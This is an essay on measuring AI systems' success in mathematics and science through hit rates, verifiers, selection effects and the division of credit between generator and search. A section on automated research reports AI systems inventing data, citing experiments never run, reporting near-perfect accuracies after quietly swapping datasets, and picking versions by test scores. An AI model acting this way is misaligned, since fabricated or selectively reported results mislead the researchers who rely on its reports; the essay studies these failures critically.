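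The mathematician Ben Green had asked whether two families of functions are the same. The agent settled this for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that the question was about complex-valued ones. A numerical search turned up a possible counterexample to that version, and the agent proved that it works. A similar dispute followed OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the equations of fluid flow, which came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports disagreement over whether the proof's formal statement captures the informal one.

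Selection makes the problem worse because a misstated conjecture is often easier to prove than the intended one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 formal statements contain a mistake that makes them easy. If an agent proves 1% of the 950 sound statements and 40% of the faulty ones, it will have about 10 proofs of intended conjectures and 20 of misstated ones. About two thirds of its successes are then false positives, even though the checker made no errors.

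There are partial safeguards against misstated conjectures. When Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model translate 492 conjectures about number sequences into Lean, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the sequence's known opening terms. People then reviewed the results and accepted 44 proofs of conjectures that were correctly stated and previously unproven. Reviewing only the statements that an agent has resolved saves a great deal of work, because a misstated conjecture that nobody proves does not affect the list of successes, although it still distorts the count of failures.

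### Successes without failures

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao complains that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability does not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom divide this complaint into four criticisms and add a fifth.

Developers announce successes and not failures, which leaves what Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator". Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, used a language model to review 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026. The papers that disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution by AI contained 717 records of named open problems, and the model labelled 510 of them (71%) as fully resolved, based on the papers' own descriptions. This is not a success rate, because few people write a paper about a problem that their AI failed to solve.

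Liu reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems that its model had attempted. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, so the share of problems solved could be about 9% if one counts families or 18% if one counts manuscripts. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and within days three were withdrawn and fourteen were revised.

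Announcements also often leave out the number of attempts, the computing used, and the amount of human help. An expert who suggests a promising approach has done part of the generating, and if the prompts remain private, nobody else can judge how much.

Overlap with the literature is harder to rule out, since a model may repeat a proof from its training text or find one online. Lean would accept that proof just as it would a new one. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested seven AI agents on 40 problems that had been solved in 2026. Without outside material, the best agent solved seven problems. With web access, the best solved 27, nearly always after fetching the published solution.

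Adamczewski and Bloom also criticize developers for seldom trying different models on the same problems. If only one model has attempted a conjecture, its success doesn't show whether it is better than the others or merely the first one somebody tried.

### Sixty-eight open conjectures

FrontierMath Erdős is their attempt to address these criticisms. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems open there, each interesting and hard enough that a human proof or disproof would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Many earlier AI successes on the site were on forgotten problems that could be solved with small changes to well-known methods.

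Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. They had no human help or internet access, but could use algebra software and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. The papers could contain known methods but no complete solution, since none existed in August 2026.

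A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra disproved the conjecture in problem 74, about how many colours certain infinite networks need, and proved the one in problem 126, about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of whole numbers.

A pricing error complicates the comparison. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used the rates of a model about half as expensive, and attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. This correction is imperfect because Astra might have paced its work differently if the software had shown it the true remaining budget.

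Since all the models had the same checker, statements and tools, the difference in results between Astra and the other four comes from the generators. Two failures by one model are weak evidence about that model. But if each of the other four had a 50% chance of success on each of the two conjectures, all eight attempts would have failed only 0.4% of the time.

The hit rate here is the chance that a model both finds a proof and formalises it in Lean within the budget, so the score does not measure mathematical ability alone. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it, especially if the argument uses standard theorems that Lean's library lacks. The rate also applies to models of mid-2026, some months before the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

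### What the repeated attempts show

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying tools. Including these attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures. The last column gives Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression of how many distinct arguments the successful attempts contained.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Different arguments |
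|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 3 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 1 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 1 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 1 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none | none |

Problem 74 clearly has a high hit rate. Astra succeeded in all five attempts other than the benchmark attempt that singled the problem out, which would happen only 3% of the time if the hit rate were 50%. The evidence is weaker for problem 126, where three further successes would happen 12.5% of the time at that rate. For both problems, a single attempt at $300 was probably enough, and more attempts could not raise the number of conjectures resolved.

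Repeated attempts did improve the theorem for problem 126. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that for a set of $n$ numbers, the number of primes grows at least as fast as $\log n$, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra's three proofs show that it grows at least as fast as $n^{1/8}$, $n^{1/3}$ and $n^{1/2}$, respectively. Each bound answers the question, so Lean accepts all three proofs. Picking the last, which is much the strongest, requires a selector that can rank results. On problem 1, the two successes used essentially the same argument, so the second increased confidence in the hit rate without improving the mathematical result.

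Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, so the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate on either problem runs from about 1% to 90%. These were also just two of the many conjectures it attempted. If fifteen of those conjectures each had a hit rate of 5%, three attempts at each would resolve about two of them, and only luck would separate those two from the other thirteen. The results are also consistent with Astra solving 548 and 571 fairly often and having almost no chance on the rest.

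If the successes were lucky draws from a larger group of problems within reach, paying for more attempts should solve others, but if the remaining problems are out of reach, the money would be wasted. Ten more attempts at each of the two conjectures would help distinguish these cases. At a success rate of one in three, about seven of the twenty attempts would succeed, compared with about one at a rate of 5%.

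The 172 failures are also weak evidence about any single conjecture. There were about three per conjecture, and three failures in a row happen 30% of the time even when the hit rate is one in three. The failures are more informative together, but a hit rate calculated from them alone would be wrong, because these 56 conjectures were grouped only because they had never succeeded. Including the two conjectures that succeeded once gives two successes in 178 attempts, an average hit rate of about 1%.

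Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a resolution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate. But all the attempts cost over $220,000, and the successful runs on problems 1, 74 and 126 account for less than $4,000 of that. If we charge the failures on the other conjectures to problems 548 and 571, each of those two cost about $100,000, although the winning runs cost only $363 and $617. As in the earlier experiments on coverage, the easy tasks are solved early and the later ones are much more expensive.

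The later successes may not be due to repetition alone. Both of those runs cost more than $300, so a single longer attempt might have done as well as three. Adamczewski and Bloom varied the budget and the number of attempts together, and they call for a systematic study of the two.

### Seven hundred problems and an unreliable verifier

Lean can check only what somebody has formalised. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) accepted proofs in ordinary language, which let them try all 700 problems listed as open on the Erdős problems website in December 2025. Their agent, Aletheia, used a Google model that is now a year old. A language model checked the answers and sent 212 of them to human mathematicians.

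The mathematicians could give a clear verdict on 200 of the answers that the verifier passed. They found 63 technically correct and 137 fundamentally flawed, and a proof checker would have rejected the flawed ones. Even if all 488 answers that the verifier rejected were wrong, it still passed 22% of the wrong answers.

It would not have helped with the 50 of the 63 correct answers that addressed a question Erdős had not meant, often a trivial one. Some of the problems contained copying errors or omissions, but more often the agent had chosen the wrong meaning of a technical term. For problem 75, the website had accurately copied a mistake in Erdős's own paper.

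That left 13 problems. For five of these the agent found a published solution, and for three more it worked out a solution that people later found in the literature. Its solutions to the other five seemed to be new, though three of them solved only part of the problem. Feng and colleagues had counted nine new solutions before they searched the literature thoroughly, and the search took them longer than checking the mathematics. Their experts thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

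Such overlaps are less surprising because "open" on the website roughly meant that at least one mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and found none, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). The answer to problem 1089 was a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training text without citing it. They checked the agent's records and found no sign that it had copied the three rediscovered solutions directly, but they could not rule out subconscious plagiarism.

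Dividing 13 by 700 gives an unreliable success rate of 1.9%, because nobody graded the 488 rejected answers, some of which may have been right, and eight of the 13 problems were already solved. The count of five new solutions is an upper limit, because someone may still find an older proof.

### Nine of 353 formal statements

Tsoukalas and colleagues removed the unreliable verifier by running their agent on all 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean. In spring 2026, the agent resolved nine of them, or 2.5%. These nine statements belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count four as unambiguously resolved. For the other three, the agent settled two of three parts of one problem, a variant of another, and two of the three readings of "density" in the third.

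The reported cost was a few hundred dollars per problem. If each of the 353 runs, including the failures, cost $300, each resolved statement cost about $12,000. The figure for FrontierMath Erdős is similar, even though Bloom chose harder problems for it and the models were newer.

The agent searched in rounds and built on earlier unfinished proofs. Lean does not score unfinished proofs, so a cheaper language model ranked them by plausibility, clarity and novelty. Tsoukalas and colleagues later tried a much simpler agent, which only revised its own drafts in response to Lean's error messages. It also solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. But they compared the two agents only on those nine statements, so the comparison could not show whether the simple agent would resolve any that the elaborate one had missed.

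### First Proof

The First Proof project tests AI systems on theorems that mathematicians have proved but not published, so the proofs are not in the literature. For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems with human proofs of at most eight pages. They ran four AI systems themselves for up to 24 hours, without human help. Thirty experts refereed the 39 resulting proofs without knowing which system had written each one.

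At least one of the four systems produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. This combined result overstates what any one system can do. However, the organisers had tried the problems on several models beforehand, with a 30-minute limit, and none of those models solved any of them.

Keeping the solutions unpublished did not remove all overlap with published work. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting the contributor's published proof of a related theorem. Several solutions copied its phrases and even its labels without citing it. But on another problem, about a randomly driven equation, one system found a correct approach that differed from the human one and impressed the referees.

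*ProofCouncil* (2026) describes the most successful of the systems and compares it with a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro on nine of the problems. ProofCouncil solved six at about $350 per problem, and the single query solved four at about $12. Each of the two extra solutions therefore cost about $1,500. One ProofCouncil run cost as much as 29 single queries, but a user without a proof checker would have had to decide which of the 29 answers to submit.

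*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems in the third round, in October 2026, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. A system called Siege declined five problems and solved three of the other five, so its users had two failed proofs to read. They could have had as many as seven if it had attempted all ten.

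Astra solved seven out of ten First Proof problems and two out of 68 on FrontierMath Erdős. The First Proof problems were guaranteed to have proofs, which contributors had usually needed days or months to find. The Erdős conjectures had remained open for decades despite many people's attempts, and Astra also had to write its proofs in Lean. Both results are fair, but a hit rate depends on the problems as well as the model, so neither figure is a general measure of how good Astra is at mathematics.

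First Proof also shows how much a proof checker contributes. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI proofs often covered routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes citing "standard arguments". In Lean, that step would have needed either a proof or a "sorry", but here the referees had to notice the gap, and they did not always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used their reports to build a test for automatic checkers. It excluded one system whose proofs were full of errors, which left about 30 proofs. The referees agreed on only 16 of them.

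## Empirical science, where tests are slow or the judge is a model

A computer can check most formal proofs within hours, but it may take months to find out whether a drug works in animals. Nobody can run such a test on every candidate, so research systems usually rank a very large number of candidates with a fast selector, often a computer model, and then run the slow experiment on a few near the top. Xu and colleagues used their learned selector this way to avoid running half of their programs.

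Even an excellent final experiment can't find a good candidate that a fast initial selector has already discarded. Drug discovery relied on such selectors long before language models, and it offers some of the best measurements of how well they perform.

### Docking billions of molecules

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. *Docking* software places a molecule in the pocket in many positions and scores how well it fits. Chemists then make and test some of the best-scoring molecules. The candidates come from virtual libraries, which list molecules that chemists could readily make but mostly haven't yet. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (2023), Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet report that the number of readily accessible molecules had grown from 3.5 million in 2016 to over 29 billion.

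The larger libraries also tested an old belief about which candidates a library needs. There are more than $10^{60}$ possible drug-like molecules, so a screen of a million random ones should fail. Many chemists thought that screens worked because the older collections were full of molecules resembling natural products and existing drugs, which proteins have evolved to recognise. Of the molecules in stock, 0.42% were almost identical to such a molecule, compared with 0.000022% in a virtual library of 3 billion. Docking the virtual libraries still found potent molecules, and the successful ones resembled natural products no more than the failures did. The virtual libraries weren't random samples, though, since their makers had chosen molecules with the size and other properties of promising drugs.

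Lyu and colleagues docked up to 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins, then drew random subsets of different sizes to see how library size affected the scores. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved by a roughly constant amount each time the library grew tenfold. For two of the proteins, earlier experiments on about 500 molecules from across the range of scores had shown higher hit rates among molecules with better scores.

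The very best scores improved faster than the rest, but many of these molecules scored well because of errors in the scoring function, not because they fit especially well. Some had shapes that would take too much energy to hold, and others had a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. In a screen of 1.3 billion molecules against one protein, over 98% of the top 100 had the second fault. There were almost no such molecules below about 100,000th place.

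Lyu and colleagues explain this with arithmetic. Suppose that one molecule in 100,000 ranks at the top of the list because of a scoring error, and that chemists can test 100 molecules. A library of a million contains ten such molecules, which take up 10% of the tests. A library of a billion contains 10,000, enough to take up all the tests, so selecting from the larger library overfits the judge.

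Larger libraries have nevertheless produced better compounds. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares two screens against AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to some antibiotics. The screen of 1.7 billion molecules had about twice the hit rate of the screen of 99 million, and its best inhibitors were more potent. It also found fifty times as many inhibitors, mostly because chemists tested 1,521 molecules from it and only 44 from the smaller one.

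The doubling is uncertain too. Five of the 44 molecules from the smaller screen inhibited the enzyme, so the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate runs from about 4% to 25%. When the researchers drew smaller samples from the 1,521 tests, the hit rate stabilized only once the samples included several hundred tests. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports a similar advantage for a library of 2.6 billion molecules over one of 7 million, but it also has only 34 tests from the smaller library.

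One remedy is to test molecules from further down the ranking as well as from the top. Lyu and colleagues simulated picking 20 molecules from the top 100, 20 from the next 900, and so on down to the millionth place. In the largest libraries, this reduced the share of faulty molecules among those tested from 100% to between 25% and 50%. This loses little because in a screen of a billion molecules, the top million may have nearly equal scores. Sriraman and Block's proposal to choose at random from the top fraction of answers relies on the same idea.

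Another remedy is to score the top-scoring molecules again with a method that makes different mistakes. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) tested this on AmpC. The researchers took 128 untested molecules with very high docking scores, and a second scoring method flagged 39 of them as suspicious. They then made and tested all 128. The last two rows below show the results, taken from *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a Practical Fragments blog post about the study. The second row comes from *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*.

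| Molecules tested against AmpC | Active | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From the library of 99 million | 5 of 44 | 11% |
| From the library of 1.7 billion | 247 of 1,293 | 19% |
| Very high scores, flagged as suspicious | 0 of 39 | 0% |
| Very high scores, not flagged | 51 of 89 | 57% |

The studies set somewhat different thresholds for "active", so only the last two rows are strictly comparable. Those two rows are strong evidence for the remedy, because the researchers tested the flagged molecules as well as the others. Leaving out the 39 flagged molecules would have raised the hit rate from 40% to 57% without losing any active ones. The method did nearly as well on nine earlier sets of results, flagging no strong hits for six proteins and one each for the other three.

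A second judge that takes more computation isn't always better. Practical Fragments describes one slower method that caught at most 24 of the inactive molecules and wrongly flagged nine active ones. Another slow method caught 37 and flagged no active ones. In the co-folding study, newer AI models that predict the joint structure of a protein and a molecule did not reliably improve the ranking of docking results.

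### Ranking hypotheses by debate

Google's AI co-scientist applies two-stage selection to ideas in biology and medicine. It consists of several copies of the language model Gemini 2.0 with different instructions, and a scientist starts it by describing a research goal. A round then goes roughly as follows:

1. Some copies search the literature and write hypotheses.
2. Others review the hypotheses for errors and novelty.
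3. The system compares hypotheses in pairs, often through a simulated debate between scientists, and a model picks the winner.
4. Further copies combine, simplify or extend the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament.
5. A summary of the reviewers' common criticisms goes into the instructions for the next round.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which were invented for chess. If two hypotheses have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that A wins is

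$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning. After each comparison, the winner gains points and the loser loses them, with larger changes for surprising results. A longer tournament removes only the random part of the model's error, so any consistent preference for hypotheses that sound detailed or fashionable will remain. Ratings can also rise from round to round without the hypotheses becoming any truer, since no experiment takes place until the tournament is over.

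Scientists then tested some of the ideas. Existing drugs that the system had suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. For liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, drugs aimed at some of the targets the system had suggested reduced signs of scarring in organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from human cells. These are early tests, and many drugs that work on cells later fail in patients.

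The remaining test concerned how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The system's top-ranked explanation matched a result that researchers at Imperial College London had obtained but not yet published. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that finding an answer already in the training data isn't discovery, and that tests should use results that nobody has released. The Imperial test partly met that standard, but some of the explanation was already in the group's published work on the same pieces of DNA, which the system could access.

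These successes are good evidence that the system can produce ideas worth testing, but much weaker evidence that its tournament ranks them well. Experts helped choose which ideas reached the laboratory, and a hypothesis from halfway down the list might have done just as well. Testing some low-ranked hypotheses too, as chemists did with the 500 docked molecules, would show whether the ranking predicts success.

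Google's team published its results in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, the same day as the team behind Robin, another system. People carry out the laboratory experiments, and Robin uses the results to form its next hypotheses. Nature Asia reports that both teams expect a scientist to stay involved throughout.

### Ideas before and after the experiment

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* directly tested whether high ratings for research ideas in AI lead to good results, by having 43 researchers carry out ideas from experts and from a language model. The model's ideas had already been selected through a tournament. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the system wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in pairwise comparisons.

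The researchers chose topics they knew, then received an idea at random without learning its source. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, scored the papers from 1 to 10. Each entry below gives the average score of the proposals, then the average score after the experiments.

| Measure | Experts' ideas (19) | Model's ideas (24) |
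|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 |

The model's ideas dropped from first to second place on all four measures. With only 43 projects, their final deficit could be due to chance, but their scores fell more than the other group's, and that difference is statistically significant on every measure.

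Careless execution does not explain the fall. Reviewers scored the two groups nearly equally on code quality and on how faithfully the researchers had followed the idea. Researchers could change details of the experiments but not the method itself. Six of the model's proposals included human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Excluding those six did not change the conclusion.

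A better explanation is that reviewers of the proposals assumed the methods would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, and they also noticed weak comparisons and high computing requirements that the earlier reviewers had missed. The winner's curse may have contributed, since the tournament selected proposals that looked good to a model, and the same features may have appealed to people.

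Ratings of the proposals were mostly only weakly correlated with ratings of the results. For the excitement of the model's ideas, the correlation was even moderately negative. This matters a great deal when experiments are expensive. If ratings and true quality follow bell curves with a correlation of $r$, the top-rated of $n$ ideas is on average

$$r\,m_n$$

standard deviations better than a typical one, where $m_n$ is the gain from an error-free judge. With a correlation of 0.1, choosing the top-rated of 100 ideas gains only 0.25 standard deviations. Carrying out two ideas picked at random and keeping the better one gains 0.56. Ranking 100 ideas is therefore worth less than one extra experiment unless the correlation is above about 0.22.

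The study covered only new ways of prompting language models, and the AI-generated ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now more than two years old. Better ratings are possible, since Wen and colleagues' model predicted results much more accurately after training on thousands of past outcomes.

### Papers that a model reviews

Some systems go further and write the whole research paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best known of these, The AI Scientist. It works on machine learning, where a computer can run the experiments. The system proposes ideas, discards those too close to published papers, writes and runs code, and builds on the best version at each stage. It then writes a paper, and a language model called the Automated Reviewer combines five separate reviews to accept or reject it.

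Lu and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with a major conference's decisions on 1,000 older papers and a set of 2025 papers. For a human comparison, they used an experiment in which separate committees judged the same submissions to another conference.

| | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted papers they also accept | 48% | 83% |
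| Share of rejected papers they accept | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of accepted and rejected papers that a reviewer gets right. The Automated Reviewer and human reviewers score equally on this measure, and Lu and colleagues conclude that it performs about as well as people. But people reject about half of the good papers, while the Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the bad ones. Suppose a system writes 1,000 papers and 100 of them deserve acceptance. At these rates, human reviewers would accept 48 good papers and 153 bad ones, so 24% of the accepted papers would be good. The Automated Reviewer would accept 83 good ones and 468 bad ones, or 15%. For a system that can produce papers cheaply, the human pattern of errors is better. This calculation treats the conferences' decisions as correct, which they often aren't.

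Language models and experts may also apply different criteria. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which reviews written by language models focused on technical validity and gave less attention to novelty than experts' reviews did.

Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop, whose reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, and the organisers said it would probably have been accepted. The other two fell short of the standard for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three typical papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. The result shows that the system could write an acceptable workshop paper, but not that its papers were as good as the average submission. Lu and colleagues also picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, checking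 among other things that the code did what the idea required. The success rate would probably have been lower without this filtering.

Independent researchers found serious faults in an earlier version. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate such systems, reports that 42% of the experiments failed in one independent trial. According to *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), which describes the trial, the other experiments led to seven papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One paper described an algorithm as energy-efficient, although it had cut training time only from 116 seconds to 115 and used more memory. Another proposed a technique without citing existing papers on it that used the same name.

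Other systems have invented results too. When experiments failed, the agent in *MLR-Bench* (2025) often made up data, even when instructed not to. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes papers that mention additional experiments nobody ran. These were usually minor analyses that human reviewers could easily overlook.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such faults in controlled conditions. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that no system could have seen the answer in training. They then mislabelled random examples, which limited any legitimate method to about 80% accuracy in some runs and 70% in others. In five of 20 runs, the second version of The AI Scientist used only part of the data or made up its own, and in four of these it reported accuracies of 97% to 100%. Some of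 the resulting papers didn't mention the change of data.

A reviewer who sees only the paper has little chance of catching this. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect four kinds of fault in sets of projects, half of which contained the fault. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the code and a full log of what the system did as well, it was right 74% of the time. Some of the faults had been inserted by hand, and a newer model might do better, but no reviewer can see a step that the paper leaves out.

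### A thousand hypotheses

Even honestly run experiments produce many false discoveries when a system tests enough ideas. Suppose a system tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true. Its experiments have 80% *power*, meaning they detect a true effect 80% of the time, and use the usual 5% threshold, which lets 5% of false hypotheses pass by chance. The system will confirm about eight of the ten true hypotheses and about 50 of the 990 false ones, so only 14% of its discoveries will be real.

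A much stricter threshold removes the false discoveries but also most of the true ones. A standard correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005%. The expected number of false discoveries falls to 0.05, but in a typical experiment the power falls from 80% to about 10%, so the system finds only about one of the ten true effects. Repeating the 58 successful experiments with new data is usually better. About six true hypotheses and two or three false ones would pass again, so only 58 more experiments would raise the share of real discoveries to 72%.

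Automated analysis can make the problem much worse, because the same data allow many reasonable analyses. A program can leave out unusual measurements or keep them, adjust for age or not, and choose among several measures of success. If it tries 20 independent analyses of each hypothesis and reports the best, a false hypothesis has a 64% chance of passing at least once. The system would produce about 635 false discoveries along with the ten true ones, so a discovery would be hardly more likely to be true than an untested hypothesis. Analyses of the same data tend to agree, so the actual number of false discoveries would be lower, but still well above 50.

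Luo and colleagues tested whether AI research systems select results in this way. Machine-learning researchers normally choose a method using validation data and keep separate test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues gave each system five versions of a project, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed the test scores, so the version with the best validation score had the worst test score.

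| Version the system chose | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Best on validation, original scores | 78.5% | 82% |
| Best on validation, test scores reversed | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation, original scores | 1% | 0% |
| Worst on validation, test scores reversed | 10% | 49% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores to choose among versions. With five versions and 10,000 test examples, luck would inflate the winner's accuracy by only about half a percentage point. A bigger worry is that a version that does badly on validation data but very well on test data probably contains a mistake.

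Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test data or deliberately reported only the most favorable measure. But when The AI Scientist saw the best published score for each of 20 datasets, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%. Choosing easy datasets can make a method look better than it is, even if every reported number is correct.

Complete logs record how many analyses a system tried, so readers can correct for that number. Researchers can also compare a claimed discovery with what chance would produce. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested claims about radiation biology from KOSMOS, an AI research system, against simple null models, which describe what the data would look like if there were no real effect. To check a whole automated procedure in the same way, researchers can shuffle the data so that there is nothing to find,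 run the procedure again and count its discoveries. If it makes 60 discoveries in the shuffled data and 65 in the real data, most of the 65 are probably false.

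## Dividing the credit, and when the result is an insight

Once a discovery has survived such checks, a short formula seems to give exactly how much of the credit belongs to the generator and how much to the search.

### Credit in bits

Let $q$ be the probability that a blind draw hits the target, where "blind" means made without any knowledge of the problem, and let $p$ be the generator's hit rate. Then

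$$\log_2\frac{1}{q}=\log_2\frac{p}{q}+\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

The left side is the difficulty of the whole task in bits. The first term on the right is the generator's share, since it measures how much more likely the generator is to hit the target than a blind draw. The second term is the share left to search, which means drawing many candidates and recognising the good one.

If $q$ is $2^{-100}$ and $p$ is $2^{-10}$, the generator supplies 90 of the 100 bits and search supplies 10. Blind drawing would take about $10^{30}$ candidates on average, while the generator needs about 1,000.

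The thief with the stolen bank card is a smaller example of the same division. A random guess at a four-digit code succeeds once in 10,000 times, so the task is worth 13.3 bits. If one cardholder in five uses a date, each of the 366 dates has a 1 in 1,830 chance of being right. Knowing this habit supplies 2.5 bits, and trying the dates has to supply the other 10.8. A generator's share can also be negative. If only one cardholder in 100 used a date, trying dates would be worse than guessing at random, and the share would be about −1.9 bits.

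The search term also shows how good the selector must be. If one candidate in 1,024 is good, the selector must supply more than 10 bits for most accepted candidates to be good. That is, it must be over 1,000 times as likely to accept a good candidate as a bad one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a similar calculation in the essay *Einstein’s Arrogance*. Picking the correct hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence. A test that lets through one wrong hypothesis in a million supplies about 20 bits, so about 100 wrong hypotheses remain.

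Yudkowsky uses this to defend a remark of Einstein's. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington led expeditions to observe a solar eclipse and test Einstein's general theory of relativity. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations disagreed with the theory, he replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that Einstein could hardly have thought of the right equations without evidence that already pointed to them. It would be an odd coincidence if he had just enough evidence to think of the theory but too little to be confident in it, so he probably had far more than enough. In terms of the formula, Einstein's $p$ was close to 1, so Eddington's test could add little.

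The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on the essay that most theorists who believe in their theories are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. If 1,000 theorists each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, there is a 63% chance that at least one is, and people will remember that one. Yudkowsky is right that a single guess with no evidence is unlikely to hit a 27-bit target, but 17 bits of evidence and about 1,000 theorists would often be enough. We can't tell from a single success, picked *because* it succeeded, whether the theorist had enough evidence to find the answer alone or was the lucky one among many.

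### Choosing the baseline

The formula requires a value for $q$, and it is often unclear which draw should count as blind. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay remarked that Einstein's field equation is very simple. Once a physicist has decided to describe gravity as the curvature of spacetime, there are few sensible alternatives to it. The equation is therefore worth only a few bits if the blind draw is from equations of that kind, but a great many if it is from all possible theories of gravity.

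The calendar function has the same problem. Suppose the function is 200 characters long, and a blind draw means typing 200 characters at random from a set of 100. Finding that exact program then takes about 1,329 bits. If a blind draw instead means picking from a library of a million working functions, one of which merges appointments, the task takes about 20 bits. At the language model's hit rate of 3%, search contributes about 5 bits in both cases, so the model contributes about 1,324 bits in the first case and 15 in the second.

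Search's share can therefore be measured, but the generator's share depends on the choice of baseline $q$, which is a convention. The baseline cancels out when two generators are compared, so a model with a hit rate of 3% always contributes 3.3 bits more than a model with a hit rate of 0.3%.

Bits also measure improbability, not effort or merit. Ten bits of search might mean 1,000 runs of a test suite, which take a few minutes, or 1,000 clinical trials, which nobody could afford. The generator's share of the credit includes what it learned from the people who wrote its training text, so it is not the same as the share due to the company that trained the model.

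Credit is also hard to divide when a result needs both parts. With 100 candidates, the calendar model and the test suite succeed 95% of the time. The model with a single unchecked answer succeeds 3% of the time, and the test suite without a model never succeeds. If we credit each part with what we would lose by removing it, the model gets 95 percentage points and the tests get 92. These add up to 187, far more than the 95 points to be divided.

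We could instead add the parts one at a time and credit each with the points it adds. If the model comes first, it gets 3 points and the tests, with the 99 extra candidates they make useful, get 92. If the tests come first, they get nothing and the model gets 95. Averaging the two orders gives the model 49 points and the tests 46. Game theorists call this average the *Shapley value*. It has some attractive properties, but it is one of several reasonable rules, and nothing about the calendar program makes its division the true one.

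### Swapping parts and repeating runs

It is easier to say what would have happened if one part had been different.

| Test | What stays fixed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the generator | Selector, number of candidates, problem | How much better one generator's hit rate is than another's |
| Swap the selector | The pool of candidates | How much of the pool's value the judge recovers |
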